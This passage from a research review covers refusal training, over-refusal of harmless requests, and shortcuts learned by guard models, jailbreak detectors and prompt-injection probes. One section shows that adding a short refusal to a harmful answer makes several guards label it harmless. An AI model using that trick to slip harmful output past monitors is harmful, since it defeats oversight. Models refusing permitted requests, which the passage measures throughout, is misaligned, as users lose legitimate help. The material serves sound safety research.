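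In Kim and Kim's mixture, the safety dataset is a quarter the size of the ordinary one, so the model should refuse any prompt that is more than four times as likely to appear in the safety dataset as in the ordinary data. Suppose the word "kill" appears in 5 percent of the harmful prompts and 0.05 percent of the ordinary ones. A model that relied only on this word would refuse prompts containing it at odds of 25 to 1, even when the user wants to kill a frozen Python process. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses that request to illustrate over-refusal, and points out that strengthening safety training can increase refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. One reason, by the same calculation, is that putting more weight on the harmful examples multiplies the odds of refusal by the same factor for every prompt.

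### Refusal triggers

In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) looked for what they call refusal triggers, the harmless parts of harmful training prompts that models learn to refuse. To extract one, they had GPT-4o list the harmless events in a harmful prompt, then rewrite the prompt with as few changes as possible to remove the harm but keep those events. For example, a request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request to access the cabinet and retrieve documents "legally and securely". They then gave the rewritten prompt to GPT-4o and repeated the extraction if it declined to answer.

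GPT-4o also wrote three rewordings of each trigger, at increasing distances from the original. The nearest kept every entity and action, the middle one could drop one of them, and the farthest could drop several. The filing-cabinet trigger became a question about obtaining documents safely from an office.

The researchers then trained two models to refuse the original harmful prompts. One was an "uncensored" Llama 3, which had complied with most harmful requests. The other was Llama 2, trained with a variant in which each refusal follows a few agreeable words. The table shows how often the models refused the harmless requests when benign examples had 80 percent of the weight in the loss.

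| Harmless request | Llama 3 before (%) | Llama 3 after (%) | Llama 2 before (%) | Llama 2 after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 3.6 | 71.4 | 22.2 | 66.9 |
| Paraphrase | 3.2 | 70.6 | 16.6 | 66.1 |
| One element may be dropped | 3.2 | 64.3 | 14.9 | 62.2 |
| Several may be dropped | 2.0 | 45.4 | 3.2 | 31.7 |

Paraphrasing made almost no difference, so the models had not simply memorized strings of words. Refusals fell clearly only when the request lost some of its content. Part of that drop did not come from the new training, because Llama 2 refused the vaguest requests less often even before it. For Llama 2, training raised refusals by 45 points on the triggers, 50 and 47 points on the next two versions of the requests, and 29 points on the vaguest version.

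Xue and colleagues found a similar pattern in Llama 2's internal activations. After the model was trained on harmful prompts alone, the ordinary user questions it refused were closer to the extracted triggers than the ones it answered. However, a request close to a trigger is also close to the harmful prompt the trigger came from. Neither result shows whether the model learned to associate the harmless words with refusal or refuses requests that resemble the harmful request as a whole.

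### Training on matched harmless requests

If a model learns to refuse any prompt with the features that harmful prompts share, harmless examples from an unrelated dataset should do little to prevent it. Xue and colleagues tested this by replacing about 22,000 Alpaca examples with 248 harmless requests built from the triggers, each paired with a helpful answer. The table gives the results for the uncensored Llama 3. In the upper rows, a lower rate means less over-refusal. The lower rows show how often the model failed to refuse harmful requests.

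| Test | Before training (%) | With Alpaca (%) | With trigger-matched data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused: Koala, user questions | 5.0 | 57.2 | 21.1 |
| Refused: JailbreakBench, benign half | 10.0 | 96.0 | 56.0 |
| Refused: GSM8K, school math | 0.0 | 95.8 | 1.0 |
| Refused: SQL tasks | 0.8 | 99.1 | 5.4 |
| Refused: OR-Bench, hard benign prompts | 16.8 | 99.9 | 59.2 |
| Not refused: SorryBench | 85.7 | 1.4 | 8.0 |
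| Not refused: JailbreakBench, harmful half | 80.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| Not refused: HEx-PHI | 84.6 | 0.0 | 2.1 |

The matched data greatly reduced over-refusal but also slightly reduced safety. The model still refused more than half of the prompts on the two tests that use benign prompts designed to resemble harmful ones. Safety fell more with reinforcement learning, where the model failed to refuse 8.2 percent of SorryBench requests with Alpaca and 25.3 percent with the matched data.

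The Alpaca runs are a suspiciously weak comparison. A model just trained on thousands of ordinary instructions should not refuse 96 percent of school math problems, so better-tuned training with Alpaca might have closed much of the gap. In another test, the same researchers avoided this problem by building the harmless examples from reworded triggers instead of the triggers themselves. Koala refusals rose from 21.1 percent to 54.6 percent with the middle rewording and 60.3 percent with the farthest, about the same as with Alpaca. The failure rate on SorryBench fell from 8.0 percent to between 3 and 5 percent. Closeness to the harmful prompts therefore mattered more than the number of examples.

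All of these rates come from a search for stock refusal phrases. The search therefore counts a harmless but evasive answer to a harmful request as a failure, and an unusually worded refusal of a benign request as an answer.

### The effect of a stock refusal sentence

The wording of the refusals matters as well as the choice of prompts. Kim and Kim held the prompts fixed and changed only the answers to the 256 harmful ones. A typical answer was a stock refusal sentence followed by an explanation. Kim and Kim tried removing the sentence, varying it, and replacing it with a neutral phrase that thanked the user for asking. They trained the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on each version of the data. The table shows how often the resulting models complied with two sets of harmless prompts that contain alarming words (XSTest and OKTest) and one set of harmful prompts (MaliciousInstruct).

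| Answers to the harmful training prompts | XSTest, harmless (%) | OKTest, harmless (%) | MaliciousInstruct, harmful (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then explanation | 39 | 41 | 2 |
| Thank-you phrase, then explanation | 44 | 46 | 4 |
| One of 15 refusals, then explanation | 55 | 55 | 2 |
| Explanation only | 71 | 60 | 6 |
| Explanation that names the requested act | 80 | 72 | 5 |

The thank-you phrase is the most informative case because it caused almost as much over-refusal as the stock refusal did, even though it expresses no refusal. It appeared in every answer from the safety dataset and in none from Alpaca. Any fixed opening apparently lets the model sort prompts at the first token by which dataset they resemble, as in the calculation above. Explanations that start with the request's own subject have no shared opening for the model to learn.

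Dropping the refusal sentence had little effect on safety. Across four sets of jailbreak-style prompts, the model complied with 20 percent on average when trained on explanations alone and 21 percent when trained on the full answers. Results for Mistral-7B were similar, and its compliance with XSTest's harmless prompts rose from 49 to 75 percent.

Kim and Kim also tried to attach refusal to a single word. They chose five words that often appear in harmful requests, such as "steal" and "shoot". In each of five training runs, they added the stock refusal only to the roughly 51 answers whose prompts contained one of the words. They then tested each model on 50 harmless requests per word.

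| Word in the request | Compliance with no stock refusals (%) | With refusals tied to this word (%) | With refusals tied to another word (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 80 | 70 | 80–86 |
| Kill | 82 | 76 | 80–86 |
| Money | 60 | 36 | 42 |
| Steal | 64 | 52 | 64–70 |
| Shoot | 88 | 72 | 88–90 |

Compliance was lowest for the targeted word in every row. Most of the apparently large effect for "money" is not specific to that word, because compliance with those requests also fell to 42 percent when the refusals were tied to other words. With 50 requests per cell, a gap of six percentage points is three requests, so the consistent direction across all five words is better evidence than any single gap.

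Finished chat models are also sensitive to single words. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, took harmless prompts that eight instruction-trained models had refused and replaced one word in each with a synonym that had no harmful associations. The refusal rate fell by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model. Replacing an unimportant word changed the rate by at most 2 points. The study does not trace this sensitivity to particular training data, but refusal training of this kind would be expected to produce it.

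### Refusal as a sign of harmlessness

In guard training data, refusal wording can have the opposite effect and become a cue for labeling an answer harmless. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) counted the labels on answers to harmful prompts in two datasets, WildGuardMix and GR-Train. GR-Train is the training set of GuardReasoner, a guard that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

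| Label of the answer | WildGuardMix | GR-Train |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal, harmless | 10,651 | 19,636 |
| Compliance, harmless | 2,294 | 2,833 |
| Compliance, harmful | 8,341 | 20,491 |
| Refusal, harmful | 0 | 114 |
| Total | 21,286 | 43,074 |

Labeling every refusal harmless and every other answer harmful would match 89.2 percent of these labels in WildGuardMix and 93.2 percent in GR-Train. In GR-Train, 87.4 percent of the harmless answers are refusals, compared with 0.55 percent of the harmful ones, so a refusal shifts the log-odds toward "harmless" by log(0.874/0.0055), or about 5.1. In WildGuardMix the shift is infinite because none of the harmful answers are refusals. The instruction to write both refusals and compliant answers for each prompt balanced the two kinds of answer, but refusal remained strongly correlated with the harmless label.

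WildGuardMix has almost no answers labeled as both refusals and harmful, partly because of how refusal is defined. Rao and colleagues count an answer that refuses and then complies as compliance, so a harmful answer of this kind would appear in the table as harmful compliance. The counts therefore don't show how often harmful answers contain refusal wording, which determines whether a guard can safely rely on that wording.

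### Testing guards with added refusals

To test whether guards rely on refusal wording, Feng and colleagues added a short refusal to each of 282 harmful answers from WildGuardMix's test set, leaving the harmful content unchanged. They counted how often a guard that had correctly flagged the original answer called the edited one harmless. As a control, they added neutral sentences in the same place. They tried three refusals and three neutral sentences, and for each set they counted an answer as missed if any of the three changed the verdict.

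| Guard | Training data | Harmful answers caught, no change (%) | Newly missed with a refusal (%) | Newly missed with control text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | WildGuardMix | 67.4 | 37.7 | 0.7 |
| GuardReasoner-1B | GR-Train | 74.1 | 21.7 | 5.0 |
| GuardReasoner-8B | GR-Train | 75.5 | 16.0 | 5.7 |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | Undisclosed | 64.2 | 18.1 | 4.6 |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | Undisclosed | 62.4 | 6.4 | 4.3 |
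| Nemotron Safety Guard, 8B | Aegis2 | 71.3 | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning, 4B | Derived from Aegis2 | 64.9 | 4.9 | 3.5 |

The percentage of missed answers is calculated from all 282, including those the guard never caught. WildGuard-7B went from catching 67 percent to catching about 30 percent, so it lost more than half of its detections when the text was added. On the Aegis2 test set, it newly missed 54.8 percent. Control text had almost no effect on it, so the cause must be what the added text expressed, not the interruption. More complete refusals also caused more misses than fragments did.

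This is direct evidence that the guards used a refusal phrase as a shortcut for judging an answer harmless, because the harmful content stayed the same while the verdict changed. Confusion between detecting harm and detecting refusals doesn't fully explain the result. WildGuard-7B also labels whether an answer is a refusal, and in 38 percent of the cases where an added refusal changed its harm verdict, it didn't newly label the answer a refusal. For Qwen3Guard-8B, another guard with undisclosed training data, the share was 81 percent.

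In ordinary use, a refusal is good evidence that an answer is safe. Even in GR-Train, 99.4 percent of the refusals to harmful prompts are harmless. A guard that ignored refusals might flag more safe answers. Relying on refusals becomes dangerous when a model declines and then complies, or when someone manipulates it into doing so.

### Why the Aegis2 guards did better

The guards trained on Aegis2 data were hardly more affected by refusals than by control text. Feng and colleagues connect this to the variety of Aegis2's safe answers. Ghosh and colleagues had Gemma refuse directly, but also offer other help, explain possible harms or steer the conversation elsewhere. A guard trained on these answers has to recognize safe responses that contain no standard refusal.

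The comparison is only correlational, because the guards differ in more than their data. WildGuard started from Mistral-7B, while Ghosh and colleagues started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained only a small set of added parameters, and mixed in examples of keeping a conversation on topic. Meta built Llama Guard 3 8B from the same Llama model with different data. It too was only slightly more sensitive to refusals than to control text in this test, so the starting model may explain part of the difference. However, Llama Guard 3 8B did worse on the Aegis2 test set, where it newly missed 12.2 percent.

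The choice of test phrases may also have favored the Aegis2 guards. Feng and colleagues based the three test refusals on the most frequent ones in WildGuardMix. Gemma generated all the refusals added to Aegis2, so a guard trained on them could have learned to label responses with Gemma's typical phrasing as safe instead. Testing the Aegis2 guards with Gemma-style refusals would show whether the varied data removed the shortcut or only changed the text that triggers it.

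The log-odds calculation also suggests that variety among safe answers can't be the whole explanation, because a refusal stops being a near-certain sign of safety only when harmful answers contain refusals too. Adding enough safe answers without refusals to GR-Train to halve the share of harmless answers that are refusals would lower the weight of a refusal only from 5.1 to 4.4. Increasing the number of harmful answers with refusals from 114 to 1,140 would instead lower it to 2.8.

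### Suppressing the shortcut inside a guard

Feng and colleagues also tried to remove the shortcut without retraining the guards' weights. They gave every attention head and neuron in a guard an on-off switch and trained the switches to sort these components into two groups. The group left on had to reproduce the guard's normal verdicts on genuine refusals and compliant answers. The group switched off, when run alone, had to reproduce its mistaken verdicts on up to 300 harmful answers with added refusals. A penalty kept the second group small. The researchers then permanently disabled that group, which contained 0.7 to 8.6 percent of the components.

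Across seven guards, the repair cut the average share of newly missed answers from 16.4 to 3.4 percent. The share fell from 37.7 to 2.9 percent for WildGuard-7B, but only from 21.7 to 11.7 percent for GuardReasoner-1B. On BeaverTails, which was not used to train the switches, the average fell from 17.0 to 4.0 percent. The guards recognized genuine refusals about as well as before, so they did not need the disabled components for that task.

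The average F1 score, which combines the share of harmful answers caught with the share of alarms that are correct, barely changed, going from 75.3 to 75.0. Since most of the repaired guards caught more harmful answers than before, even without any added text, this implies that they also raised more false alarms. For Llama Guard 3 1B, the scores imply that the share of correct alarms fell from about 70 to 56 percent. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the guards calling answers harmful more often in general. The researchers also trained and tested the switches with the same three refusals, so it is unclear how well the repair handles other phrasing.

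### Refusals learned before safety training

A model may learn to refuse before it is fine-tuned. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) tested the base version of Olmo-3-7B, which had not yet gone through instruction or safety training. They gave it XSTest's 200 unsafe and 250 safe prompts in a simple user-and-assistant format and sampled eight answers to each. It refused 56.3 percent of the unsafe prompts and 5.5 percent of the safe ones.

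A base model's training data can include more than ordinary web text. Olmo 3's later pretraining data include synthetic reasoning traces and question-answer sets, and Wang and colleagues found documents with paragraphs that open like a chatbot's refusal. The model could have learned to refuse from these documents, even though nobody assembled them to teach refusal.

The first few words of an answer strongly affected whether the base model refused. When the researchers supplied an apologetic opening, the model refused 99 percent of the unsafe prompts and 89 percent of the safe ones. With an opening typical of reasoning traces, it refused 82 percent of the unsafe prompts and only 4 percent of the safe ones. Openings that signaled agreement lowered refusals of unsafe prompts. Even before any safety training, then, a stock refusal opening led the model to refuse most prompts, whether safe or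 unsafe. This may help explain why the stock sentence did so much damage in Kim and Kim's experiments, since fine-tuning only had to make that opening more likely.

The rates for the apologetic opening are less certain than they look, because Wang and colleagues graded the answers with WildGuard and included the supplied opening in the text it graded. In Feng and colleagues' tests, adding refusals to answers made WildGuard mistake compliant answers for refusals and harmful answers for harmless ones. The figures without a supplied opening are less prone to this error, although the model sometimes apologizes on its own.

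Wang and colleagues also compared the model's activations after each opening with its activations on training documents. An apologetic opening moved the activations closer to those for refusal-like documents, and the reasoning opening moved them closer to those for reasoning traces. This fits the idea that the model associates each opening with the kind of document it usually began, but similarity does not prove that those documents caused the behavior. The researchers did establish causation for mathematics, by replacing "okay" with "chicken" throughout a training mixture. The model trained on it solved 37.2 percent of a set of math problems when its answer began with "chicken", compared with 2.4 percent after training on the original text. They did not run a similar experiment on refusals.

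Apologetic and agreeable openings had similar effects in Olmo and in the Qwen3 base models with 4 and 14 billion parameters, but the opening that made Olmo more selective made the Qwen3 models refuse fewer unsafe prompts.

Existing refusal habits do not undermine the comparisons in the fine-tuning studies, because each study trains the same starting model on every version of its data. But they do limit what we can learn from those studies about where refusal behavior comes from. Kim and Kim began with base models that may already have been able to refuse, and Xue and colleagues' uncensored Llama 3 still refused about 15 percent of the harmful requests in HEx-PHI before its new training. The added data determined which prompts the models refused, but may have taught them little about how to refuse.

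## Harmful and benign prompts taken from different datasets

Many detectors read only the prompt, and researchers usually train and test them on harmful and benign prompts from different public datasets. *AlcaTRAz* (2026) evaluates a jailbreak detector on 1,120 malicious prompts from AdvBench and two similar collections, with and without 22 kinds of attack applied to them, and on 1,120 benign questions from Quora. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) trains on 800 prompts per class. The malicious prompts come from AdvBench and two other safety datasets, and 600 of the benign ones come from the instruction datasets Dolly and Alpaca. The other 200 are harmless prompts that sound harmful, but the researchers kept only those that the model had not refused, which removes some of the hardest cases.

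A collection can also be so uniform that its prompts are easy to recognize. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) describes a released set of attacks in which every prompt contains the same harmful request, and the prompts differ mainly in the string of characters that follows it. A detector could catch them all by learning that one request. The researchers therefore attached the strings to 850 different requests, and also tested the requests without the strings.

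Researchers often pool the datasets and split the prompts at random into training and test sets, so every dataset appears in both. Some papers avoid this overlap. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) trains on three datasets, one of which has harmful and benign prompts on similar themes, and tests on others. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), every test set contains a different kind of data from the training set. For short benign prompts, the developers validated their probes on prompts unrelated to coding and tested them on coding prompts.

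### Holding out a whole dataset

Fomin measured how much a random split overstates a detector's performance. Just under half of the study's 105,000 prompts are malicious. These malicious prompts include harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a secret password, and *prompt injections*, which are instructions that an attacker hides in an email, web page or other text so that an AI agent will follow them. For each prompt, Fomin recorded a language model's activations at the end of the user's message, then trained a linear probe on these activations to separate malicious prompts from benign ones.

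Fomin evaluated the probes in two ways. Five-fold cross-validation divides all the prompts at random into five parts and tests a probe on each part after training it on the other four. In a *leave-one-source-out test*, which Fomin calls leave-one-dataset-out, a probe is trained on every dataset except one and tested on that one. This is repeated for each dataset, so every prompt is scored by a probe trained without any prompts from the same dataset.

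| Model whose activations the probe reads | AUC, random split | AUC, whole dataset held out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Fomin puts the gaps at 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points. Six of the datasets have official test sets, but these did not reveal the gaps. The Llama probe reached an AUC of 0.997 on them because they come from the same sources as the training prompts.

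The Enron emails show how a missing dataset can cause errors. The Llama probe labeled 99.2 percent of Enron's test emails correctly when its training data included other Enron emails, but only 82.6 percent of Enron emails when that data included none. Two other datasets in the pool, LLMail and BIPIA, contain emails, and nearly all of their prompts contain attacks. Without Enron, most of the emails in the probe's training data were malicious, so it may have learned to treat the email format as a sign of an attack.

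Part of the gap may be due to thresholds. A different probe scores each held-out dataset, so the pooled AUC falls if a probe ranks prompts badly or if its scores run higher or lower than the other probes' scores. The probability threshold with the best F1 score across the held-out datasets was 0.01, far below the usual 0.5. At 0.5, the Llama probe caught only 42.8 percent of the prompts from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. A follow-up paper, *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026), compared HarmBench prompts with one fixed pool of benign prompts. A similar probe on the same model, trained without HarmBench, reached an AUC of about 0.81. It usually ranked harmful prompts above benign ones, so a better threshold would have caught more harmful prompts.

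Single-class sources cannot fully explain the gap either. It persisted on datasets that contain both harmful and benign prompts, where recognizing the dataset does not help a probe separate the two classes. Across five of these mixed datasets, accuracy was 12.5 points lower on average when the dataset was held out. This average excludes BIPIA, which is 95 percent malicious.

### Features tied to one dataset

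Fomin also trained a source classifier to identify which dataset a prompt came from. It was right 96.6 percent of the time using features from a *sparse autoencoder* and 89.1 percent using raw activations, compared with 5.6 percent for guessing. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a model's activations as a much longer list of numbers, called features, almost all of which are zero for any one token. The one for Llama turns 4,096 activations into 131,072 features, of which about 47 are active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature stands for a single idea, such as role-play or profanity, which would make a classifier built on features easier to interpret.

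To find the features that matter only because of one dataset, Fomin compared the harmfulness classifier's weights with and without each dataset. Let *w*_j be the weight of feature *j* after training on all the data, and *w*_j^(−i) its weight when dataset *i* is left out. The feature's *coefficient retention* is

*r*_j = min over *i* of [*w*_j^(−i) / *w*_j].

Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full classifier, 0.5 when one particular dataset is left out, and at least 1.8 when any other dataset is left out. Its retention is 0.5/2.0, or 0.25. Retention is near 1 for a feature that doesn't depend on any single dataset, and negative for a feature whose weight changes sign when a dataset is left out.

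Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. Of the 50 features with the largest weights in each model, 14 were shortcuts in Llama (28 percent) and 22 in Gemma (44 percent). The share depends heavily on the cutoff. For Llama, it is 14 percent at a cutoff of 0.3 and 56 percent at 0.7. Six of Llama's 14 shortcuts were active at least 1.5 times as often on malicious prompts as on benign ones, so they would have looked like useful signs of an attack in the pooled data.

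Low retention shows that a feature's weight depends on one dataset, but the feature may still reflect the intended concept. Mosscap, a collection of attempts to extract a password, accounts for six of the shortcuts in Llama, more than any other dataset. Every Mosscap prompt begins with the same system message, which contains the password, and a feature that responds to this message is a source artifact. A feature that responds to users asking for a secret password detects the attack itself, but it would also lose weight without Mosscap, so retention doesn't distinguish it from the artifact.

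Removing all 14 shortcut features only lowered the average AUC within the mixed-class datasets from 0.867 to 0.866, so Fomin does not claim that these features cause the gap. But this average is an insensitive test. Removing a feature that marks every prompt in a dataset equally could not change the AUC within that dataset, however much the feature had helped across datasets. Other features that identify the same datasets may also have served the same purpose once these were removed.

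### Seven corrections that did not close the gap

Fomin tried seven standard corrections, six with Llama and one with Gemma, and measured how each changed accuracy on held-out datasets.

| Correction | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Penalize the detector if a second classifier can identify the dataset | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
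| Give every dataset the same total weight | −1.0 |
| Give larger datasets somewhat less weight per prompt | −0.5 |
| Balance the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Balance the two classes | −0.1 to 0.0 |
| Set the shortcut features to zero (Gemma) | +0.7 |

It is unsurprising that the weighting methods fail. Weighting cannot add benign prompts to Mosscap or malicious prompts to Dolly, so knowing that a prompt came from a single-class dataset is still enough to determine its label.

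Removing all information about the dataset would also remove much of what the detector should learn. Many of the datasets in this pool contain only one class, so knowing whether a prompt is harmful helps identify its dataset. Removing the 16 directions raised accuracy on LLMail by 21.4 points but lowered it by 34.4 points on InjecAgent, a set of attacks hidden in the output of an agent's tools. Removing 16 random directions changed the overall accuracy by only 0.02 points.

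Fomin concludes that the directions for dataset identity and for safety partly overlap. The probe had 9.2 percent of its weight in the 16 dataset-identity directions, compared with 0.4 percent expected by chance. But when harmful and benign prompts come from different datasets, a probe that had learned only harmfulness would also show some overlap, so this measurement can't be used to determine how much the probe relied on source artifacts.

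### Probes that fail on unfamiliar harmful requests

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found a much larger drop in accuracy with narrower training data. They trained each probe on one benign dataset and one harmful one. On new prompts from the same two datasets, accuracy was almost always above 98 percent. They then took probes trained on Alpaca and a set of harmful questions and tested them on three datasets not used in training. The table gives the range across seven models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families.

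| Harmful training set | Same sources (% correct) | Dolly, benign (% correct) | HarmBench, harmful (% correct) | AdvBench, harmful (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 99.2–100 | 79.2–87.6 | 10.5–30.5 | 12.1–43.4 |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 98.8–99.4 | 89.0–95.2 | 0.0–7.5 | 0.4–15.2 |

The probes classified most of the unfamiliar harmful prompts as benign, probably because they had learned to treat questions as harmful and commands as benign. Both harmful training sets consist mostly of questions, while Alpaca consists mostly of commands such as "Give three tips for staying healthy". AdvBench also contains commands, such as one to suggest ways of getting firearms illegally. This would also explain the false alarms on Dolly, which has many questions. Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

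More varied training data helped a lot. Fomin's Llama probe, trained on every dataset in the pool except AdvBench, detected 90.8 percent of AdvBench prompts at the usual threshold. Wang and colleagues' two probes on the same Llama model detected 41.7 and 15.2 percent.

Wang and colleagues also trained naive Bayes classifiers, which use only counts of words and short phrases. They correctly classified 84 to 100 percent of new prompts from the training sources, and usually more than 95 percent. Because these counts are enough to separate the datasets, a high score doesn't show what a probe has learned, though the probe may rely on something other than word counts.

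A test on harmless rewrites gives more direct evidence. The researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in each prompt with harmless ones while keeping the grammar and length, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". They then had it paraphrase the harmless versions to change the sentence pattern too. The table shows results for probes trained with Alpaca as the benign set.

| Model and harmful dataset | Original data (% correct) | Harmless rewrites (% called benign) | Paraphrased rewrites (% called benign) |
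|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, AdvBench | 99.0 | 24.4 | 82.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B, HarmBench | 98.6 | 24.5 | 90.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AdvBench | 99.5 | 20.6 | 96.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HarmBench | 99.3 | 21.0 | 98.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, AdvBench | 99.5 | 26.4 | 99.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, HarmBench | 99.5 | 36.5 | 100.0 |

The probes flagged 63 to 79 percent of the harmless rewrites as malicious. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned sentence patterns instead of harmfulness. The probes also flagged 40 to 80 percent of XSTest's safe prompts, which suggests that they also reacted to alarming words.

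### What else the rewriting changed

The rewriting changed more than harmfulness. The researchers asked GPT-4o for replacements that sound or look like the original words, such as "book" for "bomb" and "lauder clothes" for "launder money". Many rewrites were therefore probably odd sentences unlike anything in either training class. A probe has to classify such a sentence as harmful or benign, and the sentence still shares most of its words with a harmful prompt. A fairer test would also include natural harmless requests in the same pattern, such as "How to make a cake".

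The paraphrasing step changed even more. It altered both vocabulary and sentence structure and may have smoothed out the odd phrases, so the recovery in accuracy can't be credited to the sentence pattern alone. The study also lacks paraphrases of the original harmful prompts, so it can't rule out that the probes treat any text in GPT-4o's style as benign. The rewrites do show that these probes often flag harmless text that resembles their harmful training set, but not which similarity is responsible.

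### A failed probe and a missing concept

A probe can fail even if the model represents harmfulness clearly, because the probe may learn some other feature that separates the training examples. Wang and colleagues asked three of the models whether each prompt was harmful. The models answered correctly for 96.5 to 99.8 percent of AdvBench and HarmBench prompts and for at least 99.8 percent of Alpaca and Dolly prompts. Probes on the same models had detected at most 43.4 percent of the prompts in either harmful dataset. The researchers conclude that the models understand harmfulness but the probes fail to use that understanding. However, they did not report the models' answers for the harmless rewrites, so the models may have relied on some of the same cues as the probes.

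Another way to look for the concept is to train a probe on better-matched prompts. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on XSTest, in which safe and unsafe prompts contain the same alarming words. The probes reached AUCs of 0.878 to 0.931 across four models on types of prompt left out of training. The best text-only classifier reached 0.728, so the activations contained information about harmfulness that counts of words and letter sequences did not capture.

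The probes' advantage over the text classifier shrank on prompts from OR-Bench, where the probes' AUCs ranged from 0.669 to 0.840 and the classifier's was 0.640. The probes flagged 29 to 42 percent of benign OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful, but at most 3 percent of ordinary Alpaca instructions, so they still responded partly to the appearance of harm. A threshold that caught 90 percent of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught only 19 to 34 percent of OR-Bench's toxic ones.

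How researchers read the activations also matters. David and Fomin added a short instruction after each prompt telling the model to begin its response by classifying the input, and they read the activations at the end of that instruction. In leave-one-source-out tests on 13 benchmarks, asking for "malicious" or "benign" raised the average AUC by 3.8 points with a Llama model, 3.2 with a Gemma model and 0.6 with a Qwen model, whose probe already did very well. Asking for the meaningless labels "A" or "B" worked almost as well for Llama and Gemma, so the gain did not depend on naming the concept. The training prompts were the same each time, so part of the original failure came from where and how researchers read the activations.

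### Position and keyword rules in defenses against injection

Defenses against prompt injection can learn rules from the way researchers construct the attacks. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) notes that two such defenses, StruQ and SecAlign, fine-tune a language model to ignore instructions in data. The attack examples often place the attacker's instruction after the legitimate task, so the model can learn to ignore whatever comes later.

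*Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests for this rule by putting two unrelated exam questions in one prompt and asking for both answers. The table shows how often defended models failed to answer questions from MMLU, a knowledge test.

| Model and defense | First question unanswered (%) | Second question unanswered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, StruQ | 6.0 | 90.0 |
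| Llama 3, SecAlign | 3.5 | 34.0 |
| Mistral, StruQ | 2.4 | 62.2 |
| Mistral, SecAlign | 1.1 | 89.6 |

The Llama results are weak evidence because Li and colleagues put the second question in a field marked "input", which these defenses reserve for untrusted data. A model that ignores a question there is behaving as intended. The Mistral prompts had no such field and both questions were in the user's instruction, but the defended models still left most of the second questions unanswered. In another test, with five questions per prompt, the Mistral model with StruQ answered far fewer questions from the second one onward, while the undefended model kept responding at every position. Li and colleagues counted any response without a recognizable answer as a refusal, so some of these failures may be cut-off or badly formatted responses.

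Li and colleagues also tested five guards on 113 harmless prompts that each contain three words common in attacks, then deleted those words and tested the prompts again.

| Guard | Other benign prompts flagged (%) | Prompts with trigger words flagged (%) | Same prompts without the words flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 13.8 | 53.9 | 23.8 |
| Lakera Guard | 9.1 | 58.5 | 47.7 |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.4 | 11.5 | 1.7 |
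| FMOPS | 65.3 | 86.7 | 78.7 |
| deepset | 65.9 | 87.6 | 86.7 |

The researchers' headline figure, that trigger words increase false alarms by up to 50 points, compares the first two columns, which come from different prompts. The last two columns are a better comparison because only the trigger words differ. There, the words add 30 points to ProtectAI's false alarms, 11 to Lakera's and one to deepset's. The guards from FMOPS and deepset, which flagged about two thirds of ordinary benign prompts, were trained on the same small public collection of injections.

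Li and colleagues also report that the defended language models do badly on topics absent from their training data. The evidence for this third rule is weak. Three of the four average accuracies they report for defended models match the averages from the two-question test, so the drop in accuracy may reflect position instead of topic.

*The Autonomy Tax* (Li and Zhao, 2026), a follow-up by two of the same researchers, used 61 harmless pieces of technical text with phrases such as "bypass certificate validation". The undefended Llama 3 and Mistral models refused none. With StruQ, they refused 70.5 and 54.5 percent respectively, and with SecAlign, 24.6 and 36.1 percent. With a newer defense, Meta SecAlign, the refusal rate on benign text was only 0.2 percent. That rate is impossible with 61 examples, so it must come from a larger sample and isn't directly comparable. Still, it suggests that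 this kind of training need not produce many false refusals.

Probes for prompt injection can rely on position too. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) examines a common test in which an AI agent encounters an injection partway through a task. The positive examples are the moments just after the agent reads the injected text, and the negatives are other moments in the same attacked conversations. All the examples come from one simulated environment, so the two classes don't have different sources in the usual sense, but they still differ in timing.

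Kale and Vishwanath trained a baseline that used no text or activations, only seven numbers such as the step in the conversation and the length of the latest tool output. It reached AUCs of 0.96 to 0.98 in familiar applications, compared with 0.97 to 1.00 for the probes. They then tested the probes on the same moments in conversations without an injection. The typical probe flagged 80 percent of these harmless moments and 98 percent of harmless notices formatted like an injection.

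### Source artifacts or different kinds of attack

A detector can do badly on a new dataset because it relied on source artifacts that are absent there, or because the attacks are different. A detector that has learned to recognize requests for bomb-making instructions can't be expected to recognize an email that tells an agent to forward a user's files. Researchers need to change how they build the classes to fix the first problem, and to cover a wider range of attacks to fix the second.

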